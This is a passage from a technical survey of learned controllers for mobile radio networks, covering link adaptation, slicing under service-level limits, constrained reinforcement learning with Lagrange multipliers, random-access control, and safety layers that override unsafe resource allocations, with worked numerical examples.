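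Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network, which chooses the offset itself, on a simulated channel with no line of sight between device and antenna. On that channel its error rate was 9.0 percent, close to its target of 9.1. On a line-of-sight channel that was absent from training, the error rate rose to 27.0 percent, and to 52.7 percent for a variant that picked the transmission setting directly, compared with 9.7 percent for OLLA. The learned policy had the error rate over the last 100 slots as an input, but that did not guarantee a correction. OLLA's rule forces a correction after each failure, whereas a trained network makes one only if it learned to in training. Training on both kinds of channel reduced the error rate on the line-of-sight channel to 9.4 percent.

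Researchers have methods for explaining a neural network's decisions, such as ranking the inputs by their influence. Soundrarajan and colleagues argue that explanations alone do not show that a controller will meet a service level agreement, and they note that one popular method can take several hours to explain a whole model. Other tools prove properties of a neural network directly, but they scale poorly, as a later section explains.

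Machine-made controllers can also be readable. In *The AI Telco Engineer* (2026), AI agents write link-adaptation programs instead of training a policy network. The best program from one of the language models keeps several estimates of the signal quality and simulates what would happen next under each. An engineer could perhaps prove something about such code, but the test results are weak evidence of reliability. Every program, and OLLA, stayed under the 10 percent limit on all 50 test sequences. If the sequences are independent samples, 50 passes show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 6 percent of such sequences would break the limit.

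### Each decision shapes the next situation

A network controller's wrong decision changes the queues, which are part of its next input, whereas an image classifier's mistake does not affect the next image. Suppose the slicing agent, which decides every 250 ms, splits the resource blocks badly in one decision out of 1,000. If it corrects each mistake at the next step, it makes 0.24 bad decisions per minute on average. If a bad split instead builds up a longer queue than any in the training data, and the policy keeps choosing badly for the rest of the minute, the average rises to about 27.

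Errors in link adaptation can grow similarly. Suppose a user's traffic would fill 75 percent of the available blocks if nothing failed, and each retransmission is as large as the original and as likely to fail. At a 10 percent error rate, the traffic fills 83 percent of the blocks. At 27 percent, the rate that Wang and colleagues measured on the unfamiliar channel, it needs 103 percent, so the queue grows without limit. In this case, a moderate error about radio quality makes the controller miss a delay target completely.

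A controller's actions affect the situations that follow, so recorded data cannot fully test a new policy. A log from an older controller contains the situations that controller led to, and the new policy will lead to others. According to Soundrarajan and colleagues, this dependence also makes the work of formally verifying a reinforcement-learning agent grow exponentially with the number of time steps.

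### Learning by trial on live users

Reinforcement learning learns the value of actions from their outcomes, so it has to try some that may turn out badly. In the Ericsson training runs, 40 copies of the policy gathered experience in parallel, and each picked a random setting for a fixed share of its transmissions. That share ranged from about 1 in 6,000 to 40 percent, depending on the copy. Bad settings harm no one in a simulator, but on a live URLLC slice even the lowest share would be a problem. If half of those random settings failed, they alone would cause about eight times as many failures as a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows.

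*RSLAQ* (2025), a slicing xApp, also explores before it settles on allocations that keep outages low. Lu and colleagues describe the usual compromise as training offline or in a simulator and allowing only limited, monitored learning on the live network. OnSlicing learns online and has to contain violations as it does so, so it belongs with the methods for overriding unsafe actions.

### Simulators and live cells

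Training in a simulator replaces one risk with another, because the simulator never matches the network exactly. Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *MORPH* that many simulator-trained policies fail because custom simulators omit retransmissions, the capacity that control messages take up, and processing delays. They trained three slicing agents that differed only in the source of their throughput figures, which was a full 5G software stack, a simulator of the radio signal alone, or both. The agent with both sources met service targets more reliably. However, the software stack could measure only one active user at a time, so its measurements do not capture competition between users.

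Leaving out computing time matters a lot for link adaptation. *From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neural network took about 0.5 ms to choose a setting and more than 5 ms for a training step, while a slot lasts between 0.0625 and 1 ms. A base station still waiting for a decision has to reuse the previous setting, and in the paper's simulation, throughput fell as the wait grew. The paper's design runs training separately so that it never delays a decision.

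It is possible to say how accurate a simulator has to be. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the live cell when the same policy runs in both. Then

live failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

A guarantee of 1 in 100,000 carries over from the simulator to the live network only if δ is below 1 in 100,000. A simulator that is wrong about one packet in a thousand may be good enough to show a 10 percent gain in throughput, but by this bound it cannot support a URLLC guarantee. Establishing such a small δ takes at least as much live data as testing the controller directly.

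Randomly varying the training conditions, as in the Ericsson study, makes it less likely that a live cell differs from everything in training. But the study's benchmarks also ran in simulation, so they measure how well the policy handles new simulated cells and traffic, not the gap between simulation and real radio.

### Failures too rare to learn from

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which a rare failure hardly affects. Suppose a policy achieves a mean spectral efficiency of 3, and a bolder version raises that by 1 percent but causes one extra failure in every 100,000 packets. The reward rises by 0.03 per packet, so the penalty for a failure would have to be 3,000 to cancel the gain. The largest penalty in the Ericsson study is 10, for a fifth failed attempt at α = 2. That is reasonable for a policy that aims at throughput but far too small to offset the gain in this example.

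A much larger penalty creates a different problem, because training becomes noisy and may never settle. The Ericsson team updates its network on batches of 512 samples, and if samples were drawn at random, 99.5 percent of batches would contain no failure of this kind. Nearly every update would then favour the bolder version, and an occasional huge penalty would push the other way. The team replays surprising samples more often, which helps, but only with failures that the simulator produces.

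Data about the causes of such failures are scarce too. Rare deep fades often determine the performance of ultra-reliable links, and *EVT-Based Generative AI for Tail-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026) uses a generative model to supplement the few real examples with artificial ones. The artificial fades are only as trustworthy as the model that produced them. *Dimensioning and Optimization of Reliability Coverage in Local 6G Networks* (2025) suggests simulation methods that deliberately sample rare events. Pre-deployment testing applies a related idea when it searches for a controller's worst cases.

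### Rewards that stand in for targets

A policy can maximise its reward and still miss the service target. According to You et al., the error rate that maximises throughput varies between 10 and 30 percent depending on the environment, so a policy rewarded for throughput can exceed a 10 percent limit while maximising its reward. *ARIADNE* (2026) starts from a reward of this kind, spectral efficiency multiplied by the chance of success, and adds a penalty for each user that grows while that user's cumulative error rate is above a target.

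The same weight can also lead to different error rates for different users. Consider the first attempt to deliver a packet under the Ericsson reward with α = 0.5:

| Signal | Setting | Spectral efficiency | Chance of failure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Bold | 4.5 | 30 percent | 3.00 |
| Strong | Cautious | 3.0 | 5 percent | 2.83 |
| Weak | Bold | 0.9 | 30 percent | 0.48 |
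| Weak | Cautious | 0.6 | 5 percent | 0.55 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The bold setting is better for the strong signal and the cautious one for the weak signal, because the penalty for a failure is the same in both cases, while a success counts five times as much near the antenna. If a crowd moves closer to the antenna, the cell's error rate rises even though the policy has not changed.

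Wang and colleagues trained a policy to keep its average error rate at 5 percent. Its error rate was 1 to 2 percent at low to middling signal quality and about 10 percent at the highest, while OLLA's was about 5 percent throughout. The learned policy met the limit it was trained on, and its allocation is sensible if only the average matters, but it would break an agreement that promises each user an error rate of no more than 5 percent.

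### What hand-written rules leave unguaranteed

Advocates of learned control can fairly reply that OLLA guarantees neither throughput nor delay, which matter more to customers than block error rate. Delay also depends on the scheduler, the slice shares and other users' traffic in the cell, and no short derivation covers all of these together.

Interference from neighbouring cells weakens even the guarantees that do exist. Suppose a neighbour transmits in half of the slots and lowers the SINR by 10 dB when it does. OLLA applies one offset to both situations. To keep the overall error rate at 10 percent, it settles at a level where about 20 percent of transmissions fail in the busy slots and almost none fail in the quiet ones, where it wastes most of the 10 dB. The neighbour's choices also depend on interference from this cell, so the two controllers keep disturbing each other. Demirel and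 colleagues say that OLLA reliably meets its 10 percent target with full-buffer traffic, which keeps interference steady, but real traffic is usually burstier.

Simple slicing rules can also perform badly. In *SlicePlanner* (2026), which compares seven methods in a simulated cell, the fixed allocation missed its service targets most often, up to 38.2 percent of the time. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the result is plausible because a fixed split can't adjust when traffic surges. Some targets are impossible for any controller to meet. In one scenario for *RSLAQ*, the URLLC slice missed its target even with all 50 resource blocks, and the xApp is designed to raise an alarm in that case.

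Learned policies also tend to do better on average, sometimes much better. Wang et al. found almost no difference between their policy and OLLA at walking pace, but throughput gains of 46 percent at roughly 30 km/h and 92 percent at roughly 60 km/h. At the higher speed, repeated failures had pushed OLLA's offset so low that it mostly used slow settings. You et al. report that their prototype on real radio hardware achieved 70 percent more throughput than OLLA for a moving device, but only slightly more for a stationary one. An operator that refuses learned control for lack of a guarantee gives up this capacity, some of which it could have used for more cautious coding or spare blocks for URLLC.

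An engineer can sometimes combine learning with OLLA's guarantee by replacing the device's report with a neural network's prediction and keeping the offset on top. The counting argument for OLLA doesn't depend on where the signal estimate comes from, so the long-run error rate still approaches u/(u + d), as long as a low enough offset forces the base station to a setting that works. Wiesmayr and colleagues do something similar without a neural network. Their algorithm estimates signal quality more flexibly than OLLA and adds a feedback term that pulls the error rate back to its target. In over-the-air tests, it achieved up to 15 percent more throughput than several versions of OLLA and kept the long-run error rate at 10 percent. During a rapid improvement in the signal, however, its error rate over a 250 ms window rose to about 13.5 percent.

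## Training a policy under service constraints

When the weight on failures is fixed, as in the Ericsson link-adaptation policy, an engineer has to find by trial and error the weight that gives a target error rate. In constrained training, the engineer instead specifies what to maximise and sets upper limits on other quantities, and the training algorithm searches for the weight.

### Rewards and costs

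A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. Besides states, actions and rewards, it includes the probabilities of moving between states after each action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With one cost c and limit d, the problem is

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁) / T] ≤ d

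Here π is the policy, T is the number of steps in a run, and the expectation E averages over traffic, radio conditions and the policy's random choices. For the slicing agent, the reward could be minus the number of resource blocks in use. The cost could be 1 if the URLLC slice breaks its agreement during a 250 ms step and 0 otherwise, with d = 0.01. The average of a 0-or-1 cost is a frequency, so a CMDP can limit the share of late packets as well as the mean delay.

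*SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) trains a controller to save power while limiting both the expected rate of violations and the expected delay, though mean delay is a poor indicator of late packets. Some constrained training methods discount the costs as well as the rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 15 minutes, a violation in the last quarter-hour of a day then counts only 38 percent as much as one in the first.

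These limits all apply to averages over whole runs. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) points out that a controller cannot evaluate such a limit at a single state, which rules out methods that filter each action for safety. No single action uses up a 1 percent budget, so checking actions individually gives no reason to reject any of them.

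### Putting a price on violations

Most constrained training uses the Lagrangian method, which combines the reward and the limit in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative and acts as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

1. **Penalised reward.** The algorithm replaces the reward r with r − λ·c. The term λ·d is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.
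2. **Policy update.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO improves the policy on this new reward for a while.
3. **Measurement.** The algorithm computes the average cost ĉ over the latest batch of experience.
4. **Multiplier update.** It sets λ to max(0, λ + η·(ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size. The price rises if the policy exceeded the limit and falls if it stayed below.
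5. **Convergence.** The algorithm repeats these steps until λ and ĉ settle. At that point either the cost equals the limit, or the price is zero and the policy stays below the limit without being charged.

The multiplier has to change slowly enough for the policy to adapt to each new value. When there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. *SliceFed* (2026), a slicing method in which every base station trains its own agent, uses three per station. Wang and colleagues use one, for the block error rate, and note that a new target requires changing only the multiplier update, not the policy network. The engineer still has to retrain but no longer has to search for the penalty weight.

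Step 4 has the same form as OLLA, with the price in place of the offset.

### A 1 percent budget, worked through

Suppose training can produce only two slicing policies: an aggressive one that uses 40 resource blocks and violates the SLA 5 percent of the time, and a cautious one that uses 60 and never violates it. The operator wants to use as few blocks as possible and allows violations at most 1 percent of the time.

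Suppose an aggressive policy uses 40 resource blocks and violates the SLA 5 percent of the time, while a cautious policy uses 60 blocks and never violates it. The SLA allows violations 1 percent of the time. If training minimizes blocks used plus a fixed penalty of λ blocks per percentage point of violations, the aggressive policy's total is 40 + 5λ and the cautious policy's is 60. Training selects the aggressive policy when λ is below 4 and the cautious one, which leaves the violation budget unused, when λ is above 4. No fixed penalty produces a 1 percent violation rate. A penalty that works under current traffic can also fail when traffic changes. At λ = 5 training selects the cautious policy, but if heavier traffic raises that policy's use to 70 blocks and leaves the aggressive policy unchanged, the aggressive policy has the lower total, 65, and violations rise to 5 percent.

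Real training has more policies to choose from and moves between them gradually, but choosing the weight is still difficult. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, warn that a weight that is too small leads to violations, while one that is too large stops the policy from saving resources. When they ran an agent with fixed weights on a testbed, its three slices met their latency limit only 57, 23 and 43 percent of the time.

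The multiplier update handles the two-policy example differently. Let the price start at 0.5 and let η be 0.2, so an aggressive round raises the price by 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8 and a cautious one lowers it by 0.2. The aggressive policy wins the first five rounds. Then the price begins to cycle:

| Round | Price λ | Cost of aggressive policy | Winner | Violations | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
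| 5 | 3.7 | 58.5 | Aggressive | 5 percent | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 62.5 | Cautious | 0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 61.5 | Cautious | 0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 60.5 | Cautious | 0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 59.5 | Aggressive | 5 percent | 4.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 63.5 | Cautious | 0 | 4.5 |

From round 9 onwards, four cautious rounds follow each aggressive one. Violations average 5 / 5 = 1 percent, and blocks average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56, which is the best any mix of the two policies can do within the budget.

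An operator could reproduce the mix by running the aggressive policy one day in five. The slice would break its agreement for 72 minutes on that day and not at all on the other four. Those 72 minutes are 1 percent of the five days, so the constraint holds. It would also hold if all 72 minutes came in a row during the evening peak, or if the operator ran the aggressive policy permanently in one cell out of five, leaving customers there with violations 5 percent of the time. Drawing a policy at random every 250 ms would spread the violations out, but the queue carries over from one step to the next, so the total might no longer be 1 percent.

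Because a trained policy sees the state, it usually uses its violation budget where a violation saves the most blocks, rather than at random. This is why Wang and colleagues' policy had an error rate of about 10 percent at the highest signal quality while meeting its 5 percent average.

Papers on constrained training often cite strong duality, a theorem that the best reward under the limit equals the best penalised reward at the right penalty weight. The example satisfies it. At a penalty weight of 4, both policies have a penalised total of 60, and subtracting the penalty for the allowed 1 percent violation rate gives an optimum of 56 blocks. Yet neither policy uses 56 blocks or has a violation rate of 1 percent, because the theorem describes the optimal value, not the policy that a training run returns. *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management*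 (2025), on wireless systems that share a channel, states that standard training of this kind does not guarantee a policy that meets the limits.

### Slicing controllers with targets

Liu and colleagues built SafeSlicing, an early slicing controller with learned multipliers. Every 15 minutes it divides radio blocks, transport bandwidth and graphics-processor time among three slices. The reward is minus the total share of resources in use, and each slice has a limit of 0.6 s on its average latency. A second neural network, the constraint network, converts the policy's proposals into allocations that leave at least 20 percent of every resource free for ordinary users. The team trained the policy in a simulator and then on a testbed with an LTE base station, three smartphones and an edge server:

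| Method | Resources used | Average latency | Violations of the capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSlicing | 34.3 percent | 0.60 ± 0.03 s | 0 |
| RCPO (learned multipliers, no constraint network) | 42.8 percent | 0.70 ± 0.25 s | 12.7 percent |
| Fixed weights | 47.1 percent | 0.71 ± 0.16 s | 12.4 percent |

RCPO also adjusts its multipliers but did about as badly as fixed weights, so the constraint network probably accounts for much of the gain. All three latency limits were real constraints, but the slices ran three variants of one application, which sends video frames to a server for object detection, rather than eMBB, URLLC and mMTC. SafeSlicing's average is exactly at the limit, so some days were presumably a little over it. Liu and colleagues treat an error of 5 percent as tolerable.

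A limit on average latency leaves many packets late, and *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* measures how many. Its agent works for a virtual operator, a company that sells mobile service over rented capacity. Once a second the agent decides how many resource blocks to request. It should use as few as possible while keeping the chance of a packet exceeding a delay D below ε. The paper shows that a simple reward per packet expresses this limit: λ·ε for a packet on time and −λ·(1 − ε) for a late one. If p is the share of packets on time, the average is

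λ·ε·p − λ·(1 − ε)·(1 − p) = λ·(p − (1 − ε))

This is the Lagrangian penalty for the chance constraint. With ε = 0.1, nine on-time packets offset one late packet, which is the same ratio as between OLLA's step sizes for a 10 percent error rate.

The formula failed when the agent started with too few blocks. Below a certain number, every packet is late, so a few extra blocks bring no reward and the agent learns to request none. The paper calls this range the "unlearnable region". It replaces the formula with a hand-shaped reward that peaks at the same number of blocks but rises towards it from both sides. The weights in this reward are fixed, so training has no multiplier that could correct a missed service target.

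In simulation, with D = 5 ms and at most 10 percent of packets late, the results were:

| Policy | Average blocks | Packets on time | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile agent | 56.2 | 89 percent | 3.0 ms |
| Agent trained for a 5 ms mean delay | 54.8 | 75 percent | 4.9 ms |
| Rule that adds blocks after a miss and removes them otherwise | 54.7 | 78 percent | 4.5 ms |
| Fixed allocation for average traffic | 60 | 72 percent | 6.0 ms |
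| Fixed allocation for peak traffic | 120 | 100 percent | 1.1 ms |

The agent trained on mean delay met its target but delivered a quarter of its packets late. The percentile agent delivered far fewer late with only 2.5 percent more blocks, but it missed its target by one point. A separate run on the Colosseum emulator met a looser limit of 20 percent after 20,000 steps, or about 83 minutes of operation. Delay is the paper's only target, though virtual operators can have different delay limits. Without throughput or device-density targets, the paper doesn't constrain the three service classes.

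*RSLAQ* runs eMBB, URLLC and machine-type slices together in a simulated cell with 20 users and 50 blocks. An operator's policy gives each slice a priority and some slices a target. The eMBB slice must reach 10 Mbit/s in most scenarios, and no URLLC user's buffer may be more than 3 percent full. If either slice misses its target, the agent receives a negative reward and the episode ends. The episode also ends, with a reward of zero, if the eMBB slice gets more than it needs. Otherwise the reward is the usual weighted sum. The machine-type slice has no target, and its throughput only adds to the reward.

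Ending an episode acts as a fixed penalty because the agent loses the reward for that step and all later ones. With the paper's γ of 0.85, that loss is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 steps of reward. The penalty is not adjusted if outages stay too frequent, so the eMBB and URLLC targets influence the policy strongly but are not constraints in the CMDP sense.

The design also reserves half the blocks according to priority, which gives URLLC at least a 20 percent share. But the scheduler assigns each block at random in proportion to the shares, so the reserved share is also only an average. If the draws are independent, a slice with a 20 percent share gets four or fewer of the 50 blocks in about 2 percent of slots.

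RSLAQ kept the eMBB and URLLC slices free of outages more than 95 percent of the time in three scenarios, and about 80 percent of the time in a fourth that combined congestion with a stricter eMBB target. The paper's sample policy lists a reliability of 99.999 percent for URLLC, and an outage rate of 5 percent is 5,000 times what that allows.

xSlice takes the weighted approach furthest towards real use. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN*, ran it over the air with ten smartphones and let it learn online. Its reward is based on regret, the relative shortfall from a target. A session that needs 100 Mbit/s and gets 80 has a throughput regret of 0.2, and one that gets 120 has none. Delay and block error rate work the same way, and the xApp adds up all the shortfalls with weights of 1, 0.8 and 2. Unlike a plain weighted sum, regret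 gives no credit for exceeding a target. Shortfalls can still offset each other: a session with twice its permitted delay counts as much as one that gets a fifth of the throughput it needs.

| Policy | Throughput | Latency | Block error rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xSlice | 108.1 Mbit/s | 63.5 ms | 6.3 percent | 0.079 |
| Zipper, a model-based slicer | 105.5 Mbit/s | 116.3 ms | 6.1 percent | 0.244 |
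| Single slice, proportional fair | 105.4 Mbit/s | 245.9 ms | 7.5 percent | 0.436 |

The 67 percent cut in regret relative to Zipper comes almost entirely from latency. When a new 100 Mbit/s session started, its latency rose to as much as 1 s, and the policy took about 2 s to settle. The only hard limit in the formulation is the total number of blocks. The test sessions were mostly large data streams with tolerated error rates of 10 to 20 percent, so the experiment rewards service quality in general without constraining any of the three classes. When Yan and colleagues doubled the weights of one slice at a time, that slice almost always met its targets, and the other two did clearly worse.

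### Learned control of massive access

For mMTC devices, which send very little, the main difficulty is getting access. A device that wants to send picks one of a limited set of signals, called preambles, at random and transmits it. If two devices pick the same one, they collide and may have to try again. With M preambles and n devices, the expected number of devices that pick a preamble nobody else picked is

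n·(1 − 1/M)^(n−1)

When 54 devices contend for 54 preambles, about 20 succeed, but with 200 devices only about 5 do, and the rest retry in the next round.

In *Access Probability Optimization in RACH* (Elmeligy, Psaromiligkos and Minh, 2025), the base station broadcasts the probabilities with which high-priority and low-priority devices should pick each preamble. A multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning without states, searches for the probabilities that give the most high-priority successes per round while keeping low-priority successes above a floor. The floor is a constraint in the problem statement, but in training it becomes a fixed penalty, with the reward multiplied by a factor ρ whenever the measured low-priority average falls below the floor. With ρ = 0.5, a setting that misses the floor still earns a higher reward than one that meets it if it more than doubles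 high-priority successes.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *QoS-Aware RACH Preamble Slicing via Quota-Projected Branching Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a deep network to divide the preambles among four groups of devices. The groups differ in whether they tolerate delay and whether they use the two-step or the four-step access procedure. The network picks a multiplier for each group, and a fixed calculation turns the multipliers into whole numbers of preambles that always add up to the available total, whatever the network has learned.

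The evaluation measures the shares of attempts that succeed and collide, the share of devices that fall back from the two-step to the four-step procedure, the share the network blocks after repeated failures, and the delay of devices that get through. Averaged over five traffic loads, the controller's success rate was 5.7 to 8.2 percentage points higher than those of four alternatives, and its blocking rate was 0.35 to 0.68 points lower. The comparison used one random seed, and some measures got worse at intermediate loads and under overload. None of the measures has a limit, so this controller too is rewarded for good service but not required to meet a set level.

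The simulator also assumes that one device always gets through when several pick the same preamble, which makes congestion look far milder. With 200 devices and 54 preambles, this gives about 53 successes, compared with 5 if every collision fails. The average delay leaves out blocked devices, which waited longest. Neither study tests the ITU's target of delivering 99 percent of messages within 10 s. The success rate per attempt can be well below 99 percent and still meet that target. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, at least one of six independent attempts will succeed 99.6 percent of the time, but attempts in a congested cell are not independent.

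### Learning a model and checking the limit at each decision

The controllers so far learn a policy, and the limit affects it only through the reward. Bayesian learning works differently. It learns a model that predicts performance and how uncertain the prediction is, and an optimiser then searches for the cheapest action that the model expects to meet the limit in the current state. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *inRAN*, and two co-authors at Nokia Bell Labs apply this to a slice with a chance constraint:

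P(latency ≤ H) ≥ ε

In each round, inRAN works as follows:

1. It reads the network state, here the highest transmission setting that the downlink allows.
2. Ten small models, each fitted to a different random sample of past data, predict the latency for any number of blocks. They are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn curves of one variable and combine them, so an engineer can write each model out as a short formula.
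3. The mean μ of the ten predictions and their spread σ define a normal distribution. Under it, the chance constraint becomes an ordinary inequality, μ + z·σ ≤ H, where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ε.
4. An optimiser finds the smallest number of blocks that satisfies the inequality.
5. inRAN applies the action, measures the latencies, updates the models and shifts the threshold H if the measured share on time differs from ε.

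Take H = 500 ms and ε = 0.7, with the safety margin of 0.1 that the team adds, so that z is 0.84. An allocation with a predicted latency of 420 ms and a spread of 80 ms passes, since 420 + 0.84 × 80 = 487. If the spread were 100 ms, the result would be 504, and the slice would need more blocks. (The paper prints the variance σ² where the standard formula has σ.)

Steps 3 and 5 belong together because the normal distribution is only an approximation. The spread of the ten predictions also measures disagreement among the models, which can shrink with more data even when latency stays just as variable. Shifting the threshold corrects the resulting errors afterward, much as OLLA corrects a wrong signal report.

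The team tested inRAN over the air on one slice with a single modem, which uploaded images for object detection. They counted the rounds in which the measured share of on-time responses exceeded 70 percent, and call the result the assurance ratio:

| Method | Assurance ratio over 300 rounds | Rounds that met the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| inRAN | 92.67 percent | 278 |
| Lookup in a table of offline measurements | 77.33 percent | 232 |
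| AdaSlicing, Bayesian optimisation with a penalty for violations | 55.67 percent | 167 |

Zhao and colleagues say that none of the methods fully ensured the constraint, which they attribute to network changes that the state does not capture. If every round has the same number of responses, having at least 70 percent on time in 92.67 percent of rounds guarantees a customer only about 65 percent on time over the whole run. AdaSlicing was at a disadvantage because it was designed for several slices and has no chance constraint. In a longer test of 2,000 rounds, inRAN reached 95.8 percent and the lookup table 85.5 percent, the latter mostly by allocating too many blocks.

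inRAN took about 25 s per round, most of it to retrain the models on an ordinary processor, which is far too slow for an xApp. The team expects graphics processors to bring this down to a few seconds.

### What training guarantees by itself

The multiplier update does support a proof, along the same lines as the one for OLLA. Since the update never leaves λ below λ + η·(ĉ − d), adding up K rounds gives

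(ĉ₁ + … + ĉ_K) / K ≤ d + (λ_K₊₁ − λ₁) / (η·K)

In the two-policy example, the penalty weight starts at 0.5 and never exceeds 4.7, so the average violation rate is at most 1.21 percent over 100 rounds and 1.02 percent over 1,000. The bound holds however well the policy learns, as long as the weight stays bounded. If the limit is impossible to meet, the weight grows without end. Wang and colleagues therefore cap it, as does *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing*. If the weight stays at its cap, it acts as a fixed weight and the bound no longer applies. The vehicular paper proves a weaker bound, in which the average violation falls to a remainder that depends on how far each policy update falls short of the best policy for the weight at that update.

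This bound averages over every policy that training produced, including those from the five aggressive rounds at the start. Violations in those early rounds matter a great deal if training happens on live users. After training, the operator deploys one policy, usually the last. In the example, that policy violates the SLA either 5 percent of the time or never, depending on the round when training stopped. An engineer could restore the 1 percent average by saving many versions and picking one at random each day, or could test the final version on fresh data.

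The bound also applies to measured constraint values, and compliance with very strict limits is hard to measure during training. If a policy just meets a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 packets, most batches of 10,000 packets contain no failures, so the penalty weight drifts down after most batches and jumps after a rare failure. The strictest explicit limit on late packets in the slicing experiments above was 10 percent, 10,000 times looser than the URLLC target.

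Finally, the constraint costs used in training are measured in the training environment, which may not match the real network. Liu and colleagues trained a slicing policy that kept latency under 0.73 s about 90 percent of the time in their simulator, but only 62 percent of the time on the testbed. To address this, they continued training on the real system, where the average costs reflect real traffic but the policy's experiments affect real users. The slicing controllers SafeSlice and OnSlicing reduce that risk by also checking actions while the network runs.

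## Overriding unsafe actions while the network runs

A limit on average cost gives a controller no reason to reject any particular action. To stop a bad slicing decision before it reaches the base station, engineers put a second component between the policy and the network. It examines each proposed action and then passes it on, changes it or hands control to a different controller. The main designs differ in what they check:

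| Design | Input | Decision rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Proposed action, recent measurements | Does a model predict that the action breaks a limit? | The proposal, or the nearest action that passes | The prediction is wrong |
| Fallback switch | Recent measurements, service record so far | Is there still enough margin for the fallback to keep the service within its limits? | Control by the learned or the trusted controller | The switch comes too late |
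| Learned safe region | Proposed settings | Do past data support these settings as safe? | Settings inside the region | Conditions differ from those in the data |

### Choosing the nearest action that passes

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, add a safety layer to a slicing policy. (SafeSlicing, from the previous section, is a different system.) SafeSlice divides a simulated base station's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality (VR) gaming slices every 100 ms. The layer solves a small optimisation problem:

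minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to Ĉᵢ(κ, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every slice i

Here a is the allocation that the policy proposes, written as a percentage for each slice, and a′ is its replacement. The symbol κ stands for each slice's share of recent traffic, Ĉᵢ for the predicted latency averaged over the slice's users, and ωᵢ for the latency limit. The squared distance keeps the replacement close to the proposal, to preserve most of the efficiency that the policy has learned. At each decision, SafeSlice works as follows:

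1. The policy proposes an allocation based on the traffic shares.
2. A cost model predicts the latency of each slice under that allocation, using the latest measured latency as an extra input.
3. If every prediction is within its limit, the base station uses the proposal unchanged.
4. Otherwise the cost model scores the other possible allocations, and the layer keeps those that it predicts will meet every limit.
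5. The layer picks the closest of these to the proposal, and the base station uses it for the next 100 ms.
6. SafeSlice measures the reward and the actual latency, and updates the policy.

Suppose the policy proposes 30 percent for video, 10 for voice and 40 for VR, and the model predicts a VR latency of 13 ms against a limit of 10 ms. If the predicted latency is 11 ms with 45 percent for VR and 9 ms with 50 percent, the layer raises the VR share to 50 percent and leaves the others unchanged.

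Nagib and colleagues have no formula for latency, so they train the cost model on simulated data. The model adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees to predict latency. The projection is exact, but the safe set it projects onto is only an estimate, so the layer cannot guarantee that the chosen action will meet the limit. On test data with latencies between 0 and 50 ms, the model's root-mean-square error was 4.42 ms. If the errors followed a normal distribution with that spread, an allocation with a predicted latency of 9 ms would exceed the 10 ms limit about 41 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take a margin of 10.3 ms, more than the limit itself. The errors are probably smaller at low latencies, but they matter more because the layer chooses the nearest passing action, which usually lies just inside the predicted limit.

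Nagib and colleagues tested SafeSlice with recorded traffic from two VR games. A VR user receives a burst of roughly 50 kB every 11 to 18 ms, and the cell carries at most 18.75 kB per millisecond, so delivering one burst within 5 ms takes more than half the cell's capacity. The tests combined familiar and unfamiliar traffic with the 10 ms limit used in training and a stricter 5 ms limit. The team compared SafeSlice with the same kind of agent without a safety layer, and with an agent trained by the Lagrangian method.

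SafeSlice had up to 93.24 percent fewer violations of the latency limit and up to 83.23 percent lower average latency than these baselines, and it used up to 22.13 percent less capacity. The capacity saving must be relative to the Lagrangian agent, since the agent without a safety layer used the least capacity. That agent missed the long-term latency limit in every kind of test, although its reward included latency. The Lagrangian agent performed well only under conditions like those in training.

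SafeSlice did worse when the latency limit dropped to 5 ms, which the team attributes partly to the cost model's error. Yet its results were very close to those with a perfect predictor, so the errors had little effect in these tests. However, the same simulator supplied the training data and the test conditions, and a live cell would differ from it. SafeSlice also limits the average latency over users and over 100 ms, so individual packets can still be late.

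### Limits that need no learned prediction

Engineers can enforce some limits exactly. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles these separately from the rest.

The DeRAN system has a two-stage shield. The first stage applies fixed formulas, such as scaling the slice shares to add up to 100 percent. The second deals with throughput and delay, which depend on how radio conditions develop. A small neural network scores the risk of the corrected action. If the score is too high, DeRAN replaces the action with one that kept service within its limits in the most similar past situation. The replacement may have worked only once, and the past situation may not be very similar to the current one.

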